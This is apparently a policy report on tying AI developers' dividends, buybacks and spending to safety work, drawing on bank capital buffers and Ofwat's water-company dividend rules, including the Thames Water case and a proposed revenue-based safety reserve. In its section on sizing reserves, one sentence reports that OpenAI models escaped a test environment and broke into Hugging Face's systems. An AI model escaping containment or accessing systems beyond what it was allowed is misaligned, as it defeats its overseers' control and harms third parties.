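# Tying AI developers' payouts and spending to safety work

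## Payouts, safety spending and the reasons for linking them

Financial rules for AI safety are laws or commitments that tie what an AI developer pays its owners, or how it spends its money, to the resources it puts into safety. The idea comes from other industries. Bank supervisors, for instance, restrict dividends when a bank's capital runs low, so that the bank keeps money to cover losses. A government could similarly restrict payouts by advanced AI developers that fail to meet their safety obligations.

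As of November 2026, no known law limits an AI developer's payouts based on its safety work. There are precedents from banking and utilities, a few proposals for minimum safety spending, and some voluntary promises by developers. "Safety spending" means the money, staff time and computing power that a developer puts into finding, measuring or reducing the risks of its AI systems. People disagree about whether some work qualifies, such as work that makes a model follow instructions better, so every rule of this kind has to specify what counts.

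### How money leaves a company and how it stays

A payout is any transfer of value from a company to its owners. Regulators usually say "distribution". The common forms are:

- **Dividend.** The company pays every shareholder the same sum per share.
- **Buyback.** The company purchases its own shares. Holders who sell get cash, and holders who stay own a larger slice of a company with less cash in it.
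- **Tender offer.** Someone makes an organised offer to buy shares from employees or early investors, usually at a private company whose staff have no stock exchange to sell on. If the company itself pays, this is a buyback under another name. If new investors pay, the company's cash stays where it was and there is no payout.

OpenAI closed a $6.6bn share sale in October 2025 at a valuation of about $500bn, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu*. Press accounts at the time described staff selling their shares to outside investors. If so, OpenAI itself paid out nothing.

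Owners can also get cash from an ordinary stock market listing. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, existing holders sold 23.6 million of their own shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). They received about $1.96bn, paid by the buyers rather than the company. The sellers were the company's seven co-founders, each of whom planned to sell roughly $260m, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A limit on payouts would not have affected these sales. This is a real weakness in any rule that relies on owners wanting cash from the company, because founders and staff of a highly valued developer can sell shares instead.

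Profit that a company does not pay out is added to its retained earnings, which are all its profits since it began, minus its losses and payouts. This total is separate from the cash the company holds. A company may have large retained earnings but have spent the money on data centres years ago, or it may have a total far below zero (an "accumulated deficit") and plenty of money in the bank. In June 2026, Anthropic had an accumulated deficit of $132.9bn and held $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, which took the figures from the company's prospectus (the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public).

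Money that stays in an AI company goes largely into computing. Buying chips and buildings counts as capital spending, and accountants spread the cost over the years of use. If the company rents capacity instead, the cost counts against profit as it uses the capacity, though the contract may bind it to pay for a decade. Two developers with identical computers can therefore report very different capital spending.

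The example developer, a company invented to illustrate the arithmetic, has revenue of $60bn, spends $30bn on research and development, earns $5bn before payouts and holds a safety reserve of $7.5bn. If it pays a $2bn dividend and buys back $1bn of shares, its payouts are $3bn, or 60% of earnings, and it adds the other $2bn to retained earnings.

### The case that developers spend too little on safety

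Part of Friedman's (2025) argument in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* concerns the judgment-proof problem. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Its owners can lose only what the company has, and the victims bear the rest. So the owners have no financial reason to guard against the part of a disaster's damage that the company couldn't pay for.

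Suppose a disaster would do harm *H*, the company could pay at most *A*, and a safety measure would lower the yearly chance of the disaster by *d*. The measure is worth *d* × *H* a year to the public, but only *d* × the smaller of *H* and *A* to the company. Suppose *H* is $125bn, Friedman's figure for the damage from Hurricane Katrina, *d* is half a percentage point, and, for this sum only, the example developer could pay $50bn. The measure is then worth $625m a year to the public and $250m to the company. If it costs $400m a year, the company will not buy it, even though the public would gain more than that. If the company first pays out its whole $5bn of earnings, *A* drops to $45bn and the measure is worth only $225m a year to it.

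This sum probably overstates the problem at the most valuable developers. At its offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5tn counting all share awards, and it held $131.8bn of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its shareholders have a lot to lose from a disaster on the scale of a hurricane. Friedman's other comparison is the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16tn, more than ten times that valuation. The problem applies in full to harms of that size, and the share price would presumably collapse just as the claims arrived. Insurance may not cover the shortfall. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic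 IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

A payout of $5bn hardly changes anyone's incentives at that scale. But it does leave less cash for victims to claim and for the company to spend on safety work, and these seem the better reasons for looking at payouts.

Competition adds to the problem because a developer that moves staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safe risks falling behind rivals that do not. Friedman thinks the rewards for being first could be enormous. If the example developer moved $3bn of its research budget into safety, it would have 10% less for everything else, while its rivals' budgets would be unchanged. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none will go first. Friedman cites Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had dragged his feet on AI until he concluded that it would happen with or without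 him. Anthropic's position looks similar on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, which is that it will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

Safety tools also earn little money by themselves. Once a developer releases a method for detecting deceptive behaviour in a model, rivals can copy it without limiting the inventor's own use of it. Everyone benefits, but the inventor cannot charge for most of the benefit.

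Friedman argues from incentives and does not measure what any developer spends. His argument gives good reason to expect too little safety spending, but a legislator cannot learn from it whether the shortfall is a tenth or nine tenths. His remedy also differs from a payout limit. He would make the other developers pay whatever damages the responsible one cannot, so that they have reason to watch each other. They would pay after a disaster, whereas a payout limit keeps money inside each company beforehand.

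### The case that the market already pays for safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued the opposite: the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand, as *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (Semafor, 2025) reports. The growth in Anthropic's sales to businesses fits this claim, but it fits the simpler explanation that customers pay for capable models at least as well. For example, thezvi attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's.

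Some safety work pays for itself. A company that buys a coding assistant will pay more for one that does not delete its files. The same company has much less reason to pay to reduce the chance that a stranger uses the model to help make a pathogen, since nearly all of that benefit goes to people who are not customers. Market demand therefore probably funds work on reliability well but underfunds work on preventing catastrophes.

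Developers also reply that they already spend money on safety and accept delays for its sake. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to keep investing in safety research and said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Business Today reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had put off its own listing to deal with safety concerns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

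These gestures have substance, and a delayed listing costs money. But Amodei's promise didn't specify a sum, so nobody outside the company can hold it to an amount. The promise is also in tension with what Anthropic told investors a few weeks earlier. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning from the prospectus that the company's use of AI in its own research may advance capabilities faster than it can develop and apply safeguards. If management thinks safety work may fall behind, there is at least a case for a rule that does not depend on management's intentions.

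### Four instruments

- A **staged payout limit** allows a company to pay out a smaller share of its earnings the further its buffer has fallen, as at banks.
- A **safety buffer** is a reserve that a developer would have to hold above a minimum, with its size set by the risk of the developer's systems.
- A **spending floor** requires that at least a set share of a budget or of revenue go to safety; the best-known proposal asks for one third of AI research and development spending, which would be $10bn at the example developer.
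- A **profit cap or pledge** is a contractual ceiling on an investor's total return, such as OpenAI formerly had, or a promise to give part of the profits or shares to a public purpose.

The buffer needs the staged limit on payouts, because a buffer with no consequence for running it down is only a target. Under the limit, owners who want a dividend must first see the buffer filled. A spending floor applies directly to the budget and does not depend on the company making a profit. If it binds every developer, it also eases the competitive problem, since no company loses ground by complying. A profit cap reduces the reward for winning the race but does not by itself direct any money to safety work.

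### Where developers' finances stand in late 2026

The effect of any of these measures would depend on whether developers have profits to pay out. Anthropic is now the best documented case. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the offering closed the next day. The offering raised about $93.5bn before fees, of which the company received about $91.6bn. A private sale of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, raised another $26.0bn.

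The results below come from two Financial Express articles summarizing the prospectus, *Anthropic IPO prospectus* for the periods up to June 2026 and *Anthropic revised S-1* for the third quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $386m | $2.98bn |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | $8.06bn |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $693m |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | $567m |

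Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 totalled about $1.3bn, while its net loss was $104bn. Of the net loss, $94bn was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed noteholders on paper rose with the company's value. The adjustment involved no cash payment. For the first half of the year, thezvi counts a positive cash flow of $3.9bn. A payout rule based on "earnings" would have to define the term, because a limit based on net income would have blocked every payout in 2026, while one based on cash flow might have allowed some.

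The question of linking payouts to safety spending has not come up in practice, because Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to the prospectus quoted in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. In 2025 the company spent $7.33bn of its $12.65bn in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $10bn, or 59% of revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The company attributed that quarter's operating loss largely to $5bn of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones.

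Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8bn is due within twelve months, about twice its revenue over the past year. Many of the contracts cannot be cancelled, and some require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Part of this computing power will serve safety research, but the figures do not show how much. So at Anthropic, safety work competes for money with data centres far more than with shareholders. A payout limit would have no payouts to restrict for now, but a minimum for safety spending would constrain the company immediately.

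OpenAI is harder to assess because, until it files a public prospectus, outsiders have to rely on executives' remarks and leaks for its revenue, losses and spending. It does not plan to list before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. A regulator that wanted to apply a payout limit before then would need the power to demand proper accounts.

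By contrast, Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta both fund AI from large advertising businesses. Both began paying dividends in 2024 and had bought back shares for years before that. A payout limit could therefore constrain them immediately, although it would have to specify whether it covers the whole group's payouts or only a portion attributed to AI. Both also sought new capital in 2026. Google announced plans to raise $80bn for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta was seeking up to $95bn by selling shares. A company that pays dividends while issuing new shares may be raising more from investors than it pays them, so a limit on gross payouts could constrain it even if a limit on payouts net of new shares would not.

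## How payouts are limited in stages at banks and water companies

Rules already limit what banks, and water companies in England and Wales, can pay their owners. A bank calculates one ratio and uses a table to find the share of its earnings that it may pay out. A water company's board must justify each dividend by the company's performance, and the regulator can fine the company afterwards if it finds the justification poor. A separate condition stops a water company's payouts when its credit rating falls too low.

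### The bank ladder

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, writes minimum standards that its members put into national law. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks kept paying dividends and bonuses while their capital fell and they cut lending, according to the committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022). The committee responded with a staged payout limit called the capital conservation buffer, now set out in its *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*.

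The limit depends on a ratio. The top number is the bank's common equity, which is roughly what shareholders have put in plus the profits that the bank has kept. This is not a pile of cash, since the bank has lent most of it out. It protects depositors because losses eat into the shareholders' stake first. The bottom number is the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which each loan or other holding counts for more or less of its value according to its risk. A bank with $100bn of business loans at a weight of 100% and $50bn of government bonds at a weight of zero has risk-weighted assets of $100bn. (Large banks calculate some of the weights themselves, which gives them room to flatter the ratio.)

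A bank must have common equity of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The buffer is a further 2.5%, so a bank has filled it once its ratio is above 7.0%. Below that, the committee divides the buffer into four bands of equal width:

| Common equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Most it may pay out if it earned $10bn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | nothing |
| Above 5.125%, to 5.75% | 80% | $2bn |
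| Above 5.75%, to 6.375% | 60% | $4bn |
| Above 6.375%, to 7.0% | 40% | $6bn |
| Above 7.0% | 0% | no limit from the buffer |

For example, a bank with a ratio of 6.0% that earned $10bn must keep 60% of its earnings, so it may pay out at most $4bn. If its risk-weighted assets are $500bn, the $6bn it keeps raises its ratio by 1.2 percentage points to 7.2%, which puts it above the top of the buffer in a year. If it had paid out everything, its ratio would have stayed at 6.0%. The bank can still lend and trade as usual, because the limit applies only to its payouts. The Basel Committee deliberately made the limit mild near the top of the buffer, because it expects banks to fall into the buffer from time to time and did not want 7.0% to become a new minimum.

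Payouts include dividends, buybacks, discretionary staff bonuses and optional payments on some bond-like securities that form part of a bank's capital. If the bank in the example pays $1bn in discretionary bonuses, it has $3bn left for shareholders. A dividend paid in new shares generally does not count, because it does not change the bank's equity. Dividends are also exempt if the bank declared them within the limit at the time, can no longer legally cancel them and has already subtracted them from its equity.

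"Earnings" here means distributable profit before any of these payouts, minus the tax the bank would have owed had it made none of them. Without this definition, a bank's own choices could raise or lower the earnings figure used to set its limit. Suppose the tax rate is 25% and the bank reports an after-tax profit of $9.25bn after paying $1bn of bonuses. The bonuses cut its tax bill by $250m, so they cost it $750m after tax. Adding the $750m back gives earnings of $10bn, and the $4bn limit applies to the bonuses and dividends together.

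A limit set as a share of earnings doesn't work for a bank that made a loss. Under the Basel Committee's separate rule for this case, a bank with a ratio below 7.0% and no positive earnings may make no net payout. Any dividend would come out of equity that is already too low.

A bank can pay out more than its limit if it raises the excess from private investors, so the limit in effect applies to payouts net of new capital. The bank at 6.0% could pay out $6bn if it raised $2bn of new capital, which would leave its equity the same as if it had paid out $4bn and raised nothing. It has to discuss this with its supervisor as part of its capital planning. A net limit would restrict Alphabet and Meta less than a gross one.

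The limit depends only on the bank's ratio on the day of the payout. A bank at 7.1% could therefore make a payout that took it down to 6.1%, and the table would restrict only its next one. A bank at 7.0% must keep 40% of its earnings, while a bank at 7.01% doesn't have to keep any. Banks asked the committee whether the table also ruled out payouts that would push a bank into a lower band, and the committee said no. Instead, supervisors are supposed to consider a bank's proposed payouts in light of its plan for rebuilding the buffer. They can also set a deadline for rebuilding it if a bank stays in the buffer during good times to win business from competitors.

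A bank can also look healthy in the table and still have no buffer. Banks need total capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, and some of that capital may be of lower quality than common equity. A bank with no lower-quality capital must meet the whole 8% with common equity. Only common equity above that 8% counts towards its buffer, so a bank with common equity of exactly 8% and no other capital can pay out nothing. A rule that applies several requirements to the same money therefore has to specify which one the money meets first.

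When a national authority thinks lending is growing dangerously fast, it can also widen the range by adding a countercyclical buffer, normally of up to 2.5%. A full 2.5% buffer raises the top of the range from 7.0% to 9.5% and doubles the width of every band, so the bank at 6.0% would be in the 80% band and could pay out only $2bn. Banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

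### What happened to the ladder in 2020

The conservation buffer came fully into force only in 2019, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary *The capital buffers in Basel III* (2019). When the coronavirus pandemic hit soon after, the Basel Committee and national supervisors encouraged banks to use their buffers and keep lending, but several studies found signs that banks hesitated to do so. The Basel Committee's 2022 review reported that in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, lending grew more slowly at banks close to their buffer thresholds than at banks with more room above them.

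The review suggests that banks may have hesitated because they did not know how large their losses would be, wanted to avoid the limits on payouts, or feared that investors would see a dip into the buffer as a sign of weakness. For anyone writing a similar rule, gentler bands would help if banks feared the payout limits, but would make little difference if they feared investors, who would react to the dip itself. The review found that markets took a less favourable view of banks with less room above their requirements, which is some evidence for the fear of investors but doesn't rule out the other reasons.

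Similar evidence comes from an older American regime in which supervisors step in as a bank's capital falls below set thresholds. Banks that fell below those thresholds in the 2007–09 crisis held back lending for a long time compared with stronger banks.

None of this proves that the buffers caused the weaker lending. Banks with little spare capital may have had worse borrowers in the first place. Governments were also supporting the economy on a huge scale, and the review concedes that the effects of that support are hard to separate from those of the capital rules. It seems clear that few banks have ever been inside the buffer, though the review mentions some that entered it, often briefly, to absorb large losses. So the staged limits probably mainly affect banks that are still above the buffer and want to stay there.

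This also means that the ladder did not prevent most banks from paying dividends in 2020. Supervisors instead used a recommendation, which had no legal force. On March 27, 2020, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest euro area banks, urged them to pay no dividends until at least October 1. These 110 banks held back €11.8bn that they had planned to pay from their 2019 earnings, according to *Supervisory policy stimulus* (Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza, 2023).

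Dautović and his co-authors tested whether this money went into loans. Its effect was hard to isolate because firms' demand for credit jumped in the pandemic, and central banks and governments were also encouraging lending in other ways. The researchers combined confidential survey data on what each bank had planned to pay and what it actually paid with records of individual loans. This let them compare lending to the same firm, in the same period, by banks that had held back different amounts. They also controlled for state guarantees, payment holidays and cheap central bank funding.

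For each percentage point of risk-weighted assets that a bank held back from dividends, its lending grew by about 4.4 percentage points more. The 53 banks that departed from their dividend plans held back 0.47% on average, which implies about 2.1 points more lending growth (4.4 × 0.47). The effect was larger for small firms and in the industries that lockdowns hit hardest. The study found no sign that banks significantly increased lending to risky borrowers or to firms that were already failing.

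The study is fairly careful, though two of its three authors worked at the ECB, whose policy it evaluated. *A new tool in the box* (2023), by the same authors, described the effect as short-lived. The policy also cost shareholders something, since other research that Dautović and colleagues cite found that such restrictions can depress banks' share prices for a while, especially when nobody knows when the restrictions will end.

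The case for a blanket restriction rests partly on how banks behave in a crisis. Earlier research found that they tend to maintain or even raise their dividends to show that they are strong. If every bank stops paying at the same time, a missing dividend presumably no longer signals that a bank is weak. When a bank may fail, a dividend is comparable to a transfer to shareholders from depositors and lenders, and in extreme cases from taxpayers. A developer that cannot pay for the damage it does poses a similar problem.

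Equity that a bank retains is useful to the public because it absorbs losses, so the €11.8bn served its purpose whether banks lent it or held it. An AI developer, by contrast, would probably spend most of what it retained on data centres.

### The water companies' dividend condition

Each large water company in England and Wales has a monopoly in its area. Ofwat, the regulator, sets their prices and can change their licences. Many belong to groups, and the holding company may have its own debts, which it pays with dividends from the water company. The licences therefore contain a ring-fence, a set of conditions meant to stop the rest of the group from drawing out the water company's money.

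Ofwat rewrote the ring-fence in Ofwat's *Decision under sections 13 and 12A of the Water Industry Act 1991* (2023). Since May 17, 2023 a company may pay dividends only under a policy that its board has approved and that follows these principles:

- Dividends must not impair the company's ability to finance its business, taking account of future investment and its financial strength over the longer term.
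- They must take account of the service that customers and the environment receive over time.
- They must reward efficiency and good management of risk.

The older licences already contained versions of the principles on finance and efficiency, but the link to service was new. Ofwat had asked for that link for years without making it binding, and found in its 2021–22 review that nine of the 17 companies under its price controls still fell short of its expectations for dividend policies. The condition covers preference shares, which pay out before ordinary shares, because companies could otherwise have avoided it by moving capital into them.

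In draft guidance published with the decision, Ofwat said it would judge a company's performance "in the round" rather than by a formula. A company that misses one target can still pay a dividend, but it should be able to show that it met most of the others. A board that wants to pay a dividend after a poor year has to give additional reasons. It may cite good performance in earlier years if it has not already paid a dividend for that performance. It may not justify a dividend by citing interest that the holding company has to pay.

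Water companies and their investors mostly disliked Ofwat's dividend condition. Of the 38 organisations and individuals that responded to the consultation, directly or jointly, 18 supported it and 19 opposed it. Opponents argued that investors would see it as giving Ofwat control over dividends and would want a higher return for the risk, which customers would pay for through their bills. Ofwat replied that boards would still make the decisions and that well-run companies had no reason to worry, but neither side could measure the effect in advance.

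### The cash lock-up

A cash lock-up is much closer to the bank ladder. During a lock-up, the water company may not transfer money or other assets to companies in its group without Ofwat's consent, with limited exceptions. A lock-up is triggered by the company's credit rating, which is an agency's opinion of how likely the company is to repay its debts. BBB− is the lowest rating that counts as "investment grade" (Moody's, another agency, calls it Baa3), and BBB is one step higher. Since April 2025 the stages have been as follows.

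| Company's lowest rating | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| BBB with a stable outlook, or better | No lock-up |
| BBB with a negative outlook or under review for a downgrade | Lock-up after three months, unless Ofwat decides otherwise |
| BBB− or lower | Immediate lock-up |

Until then, the lock-up began only at BBB− with a negative outlook. Ofwat thought this was too late and gave Southern Water as an example. The company had paid its owners while it was rated BBB with a negative outlook, and investors took years to strengthen its finances. Ofwat also pointed out that companies that start at Baa3 default about twice as often as those that start at Baa2.

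The companies' best objection was that Ofwat was delegating its job to the rating agencies. Agencies work for people who buy bonds, have no duty to water customers, typically look three to five years ahead and are sometimes wrong. Ofwat answered that a rating at least comes from someone other than the company, and it added the three-month period so that a company could argue its case before the lock-up began. Ofwat can shorten that period if a company seems about to pay money out.

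Companies could avoid the trigger by dropping an agency that gave them a bad rating. Ofwat had already seen companies withdraw low ratings without a clear explanation. It now requires companies to have ratings from two different agencies, unless it agrees to an exception, and to give notice within five working days of any rating change. A company with three ratings can still drop the lowest.

### The Thames Water case

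Thames Water supplies about 16 million people in London and southern England and has debts of around £20bn. It became the test of the dividend condition within months. It paid a dividend of £37.5m to its holding company in October 2023, and paid another dividend of £158.3m in March 2024.

The March payment had two parts, according to the provisional findings Ofwat (2024) announced that December. Ofwat accepted the £27.1m that let the holding company pay into Thames's pension schemes on Thames's behalf. It objected to the other £131.3m, which involved tax losses. A company can normally use a loss to reduce tax on its later profits, or give it up to reduce the tax of another company in its group. Thames gave up losses to the Kemble companies in its group, so it could no longer use them itself. Ofwat treated this as taking value out of the water company. A rule that covered only cash dividends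 would not have covered most of this payment.

Ofwat found that both dividends broke the condition, although it thought the board had taken more care over the second. In its final decision, it faulted the board for focusing on shareholders and on keeping the wider Kemble group afloat, according to the law firm Peters &amp; Peters. Ofwat also called the payouts "undeserved", the BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty* reported. Thames Water maintained that it had declared the dividends after considering its legal and regulatory obligations.

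Ofwat fined Thames £18.2m. It reduced the fine from 1% to 0.75% of the company's relevant turnover because it was using the condition for the first time, according to The Water Report's *Thames spared enforcement but is hit with £18m fine for dividend payments* (2024). Ofwat warned that later offenders would get no such discount. It did not add an enforcement order, partly because Thames had by then rewritten its dividend policy and partly because the company was already in cash lock-up, which had begun after a downgrade in April 2024, a month too late to stop the second payment.

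Ofwat also set out to recover the value of the tax losses. When it sets prices, it lets a water company charge customers enough to cover its expected tax, but it can reduce this allowance by the value of any losses the company has given away. Thames will then owe tax that it cannot pass on to customers. The Water Report quotes Ofwat as having carried the adjustment over to its 2029 price review, so the money should come back only from 2030. The notices describe no similar recovery of the £37.5m.

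The two dividends Ofwat faulted total £168.8m, so the fine was about 11% of what the company had wrongly paid out. Without the recovery of the tax losses, an owner who expected a fine of that size would still gain from taking the dividend. When a company is close to insolvency, its lenders would also bear part of the loss.

Collecting the fine took longer still. Ofwat confirmed it on May 28, 2025, along with a separate £104.5m penalty for failures in Thames's sewage operations, and both were due that August. Thames asked for more time, and Ofwat (2025) agreed to take 20% of the total, or £24.5m, by the end of September. The remaining £98m or so is due on the earliest of three dates: 30 days after a financial restructuring that improves the company's cash position, 30 days after the company leaves special administration (a form of insolvency that keeps the water running), or March 31, 2030.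 Thames had paid the first 20% by mid-November, according to the *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower 13 November 2025*.

The wider effect on the industry looks more encouraging. Ofwat's *New bonus rule blocks £4m in first year of operation* (2025) reported that dividend policies had improved and that nine companies had declared no dividend for 2024–25. It attributed only some of those decisions to financial strength and growth, and none to the fine. Thames, Southern and South East were in cash lock-up at the time. Parliament had dealt separately with bonuses, which the bank ladder covers but the dividend condition does not. Under a 2025 law, six companies paid their directors no annual bonus after serious pollution and other failures.

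Thames still has no long-term rescue. In April 2026 City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal* reported that Ofwat was preparing to accept promises to fix problems instead of imposing new fines until 2030. A consortium of Thames's creditors had offered to take the company over, but in June the environment secretary said the offer did too little for customers and the environment. In the autumn, lenders agreed to provide another £2.4bn, enough to keep Thames running until autumn 2027, according to LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due amid rescue deal*.

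On December 1, 2026, Thames Water's creditors submitted what they called their final plan. They would put in £3.5bn of equity, provide more than £6.5bn of new debt and write off £6.4bn of Thames's debt to them, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*. They also promised to take no dividends during a turnaround of nearly ten years. In return for a temporary waiver of some penalties, they would set aside £1.47bn to fix the company's problems. Ofwat, which earlier fined Thames for its dividends, is reviewing the plan and has to decide how many future fines to give up to keep the company in private hands. Temporary nationalisation remains possible.

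### Automatic limits against judgments of performance

The two designs differ most clearly in timing. The bank ladder sets the limit on a payout before the bank makes it. Ofwat's decision on Thames's October 2023 dividend became final 19 months after the company paid it, when most of the remaining remedies were slow or partial. The ladder is also easy to run once the ratio exists, because the supervisor does not have to prove that a board had the wrong motives.

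But the ladder works only because banking has a ratio that supervisors broadly accept, which took them decades to negotiate. The ratio measures only a bank's ability to absorb losses. A bank can treat its customers badly and still have enough capital that the ladder does not limit its dividend. Ofwat wanted to link dividends to sewage spills, leaks, investment and service, and no single number covers all of these. The safety of an AI developer's systems looks more like water service. There are tests for particular dangers, but no agreed overall score on which a regulator could base payout limits.

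A published threshold gives companies an incentive to stay just above it, or to improve the number instead of what it is supposed to measure. In banking, it may also have discouraged lending when loans were most needed. A regulator's overall judgment is harder to game, but companies cannot predict it well, investors may demand higher returns for the uncertainty, and it works only if the regulator is willing to act. Ofwat did act against Thames, but then had to bargain over payment with a company that supplies a quarter of the country's people. A government that depended on one developer's models could end up in a similar position.

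Neither regime relies on a single design. Bank supervisors use a formula, but in 2020 the ECB added a request that applied to banks regardless of how full their buffers were. Ofwat uses a test of judgment, but it also has the lock-up, in which a rating triggers a block on payouts and the company must then ask permission to pay. The lock-up seems the most useful model where no good ratio exists, because it puts the burden on the company before the money is paid out. Its weakness is that it depends on an outside assessor to issue the rating in time, and the rating for Thames came a month late.

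## Deciding how large a safety buffer an AI developer should hold

A safety buffer could pay for harm after a disaster, keep safety work going when a developer runs short of money, or make risky systems more expensive to operate. Legislators have to choose the buffer's purpose before they set its size, because the sums needed for each purpose differ enormously.

### What the money would be for

A reserve that pays for harm has to be about as large as the harm. The example developer's $7.5bn would cover 6% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina and about 0.05% of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. Such disasters are rare, but that doesn't help much. If the chance of a $125bn disaster is 0.5% a year, the average loss is $625m a year, but a developer that had set aside $625m could pay only one two-hundredth of the claims if the disaster happened. A reserve of this kind could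 realistically cover only the first part of the damage.

A reserve for safety work is much easier to size. Suppose the example developer spends $3bn a year on safety, a tenth of its research and development budget, and the law requires enough money to continue that work for two years without new income. It would need $6bn, which it already has. The risk of running short of money is real. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries' access to advanced AI, describes the leading developers as commercially fragile because they depend so heavily on investors' confidence. If one of them failed, according to the paper, another company would probably buy it. A buyer looking for savings might well cut the safety staff first.

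But the developer must be free to spend this reserve in a bad year, while a reserve for victims must stay intact through that year. A rule with both purposes would therefore need two separate reserves.

If the purpose is to make risky systems more expensive, the relevant figure is the yearly cost of holding the reserve. Suppose the example developer could earn 15% a year by investing in its business but only 4% on the government bonds in its reserve. A $12bn reserve then costs it $1.32bn a year in lost earnings (11% of $12bn). If a safer model needed only a $6bn reserve, the developer would save $660m a year by switching, so it would have reason to spend up to that much on making the model safer.

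Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, under which a developer's costs depend on the harm that happens. Their objection also applies to a reserve that works as a charge. Such a charge can work with a rough ranking of systems from safer to more dangerous, but a wrong ranking will push developers towards more dangerous systems.

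### A reserve set as a share of revenue

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI (systems whose reasoning people can follow), proposed a reserve in 2026 that mostly fits this last purpose. He would set it as a share of token revenue, the money a developer earns from selling its models' output, which is metered in small pieces of text called tokens. The percentage would depend on how capable the model is and how much of its behaviour someone can check, ideally by mathematical proof.

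| Kind of model | Share of token revenue | Reserve at the example developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised model, with proofs covering more than 80% of its outputs | 1–3% | $0.6–1.8bn |
| General model that has passed standard tests and attacks by outside experts, with partial proofs | 5–10% | $3–6bn |
| Highly capable model that can act by itself and whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $12–21bn |

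The last column assumes that all $60bn of the example developer's revenue comes from one kind of model. Its $7.5bn reserve is 12.5% of revenue, which is more than enough for the middle tier but at least $4.5bn short for the top one. If the developer kept all its earnings of $5bn a year, the reserve would reach $12bn in about eleven months and $21bn in a little under three years.

Chatwell offers these percentages as an illustration and doesn't derive them from any estimate of harm. He wants to give developers a reason to make their models easier to verify before selling them widely. He expects investors to value a company less if its required reserve grows faster than its revenue, and he thinks developers would spend longer on testing but would still race each other.

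The upper two tiers would be hard to separate, because a general model can pass all the standard tests and still reason in ways that nobody can verify, and so fit both descriptions. For the example developer, the choice of tier would move the requirement from at most $6bn to at least $12bn.

Revenue is also a poor guide to danger when a model isn't for sale. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chatwell's formula requires no reserve for a model still in testing, because the model earns nothing.

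The sums may also be too small to matter to the richest developers. Anthropic's revenue over the past year was about $35bn, so even the top tier would require a reserve of only about $7–12bn. After paying a year of computing bills, the company would still have enough cash to fill that reserve several times over. The requirement would constrain it only if it later wanted to spend the money on data centres.

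A reader of the proposal objected that banks hold capital because they lend, and their failure directly endangers other people's money. AI developers do not lend, and a financial reserve seems irrelevant to the harms that worry safety researchers most, which are extinction and the loss of people's livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but replied that the financial cost is the part policymakers can control and is probably "the only stick they have to hand".

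That overstates it, since governments can also require tests or forbid a release. Chatwell makes a stronger argument against fining developers for harmful systems, as regulators do with utilities. He thought developers would not save up for such fines because idle money lowers the return to shareholders. Thames Water's mostly unpaid penalties show that a company with nothing set aside may not pay its fines. Chatwell also suggested charging the companies that use AI for the risk of the models they choose, so that developers would have to compete on safety as well as price.

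### Scoring the risk of each model

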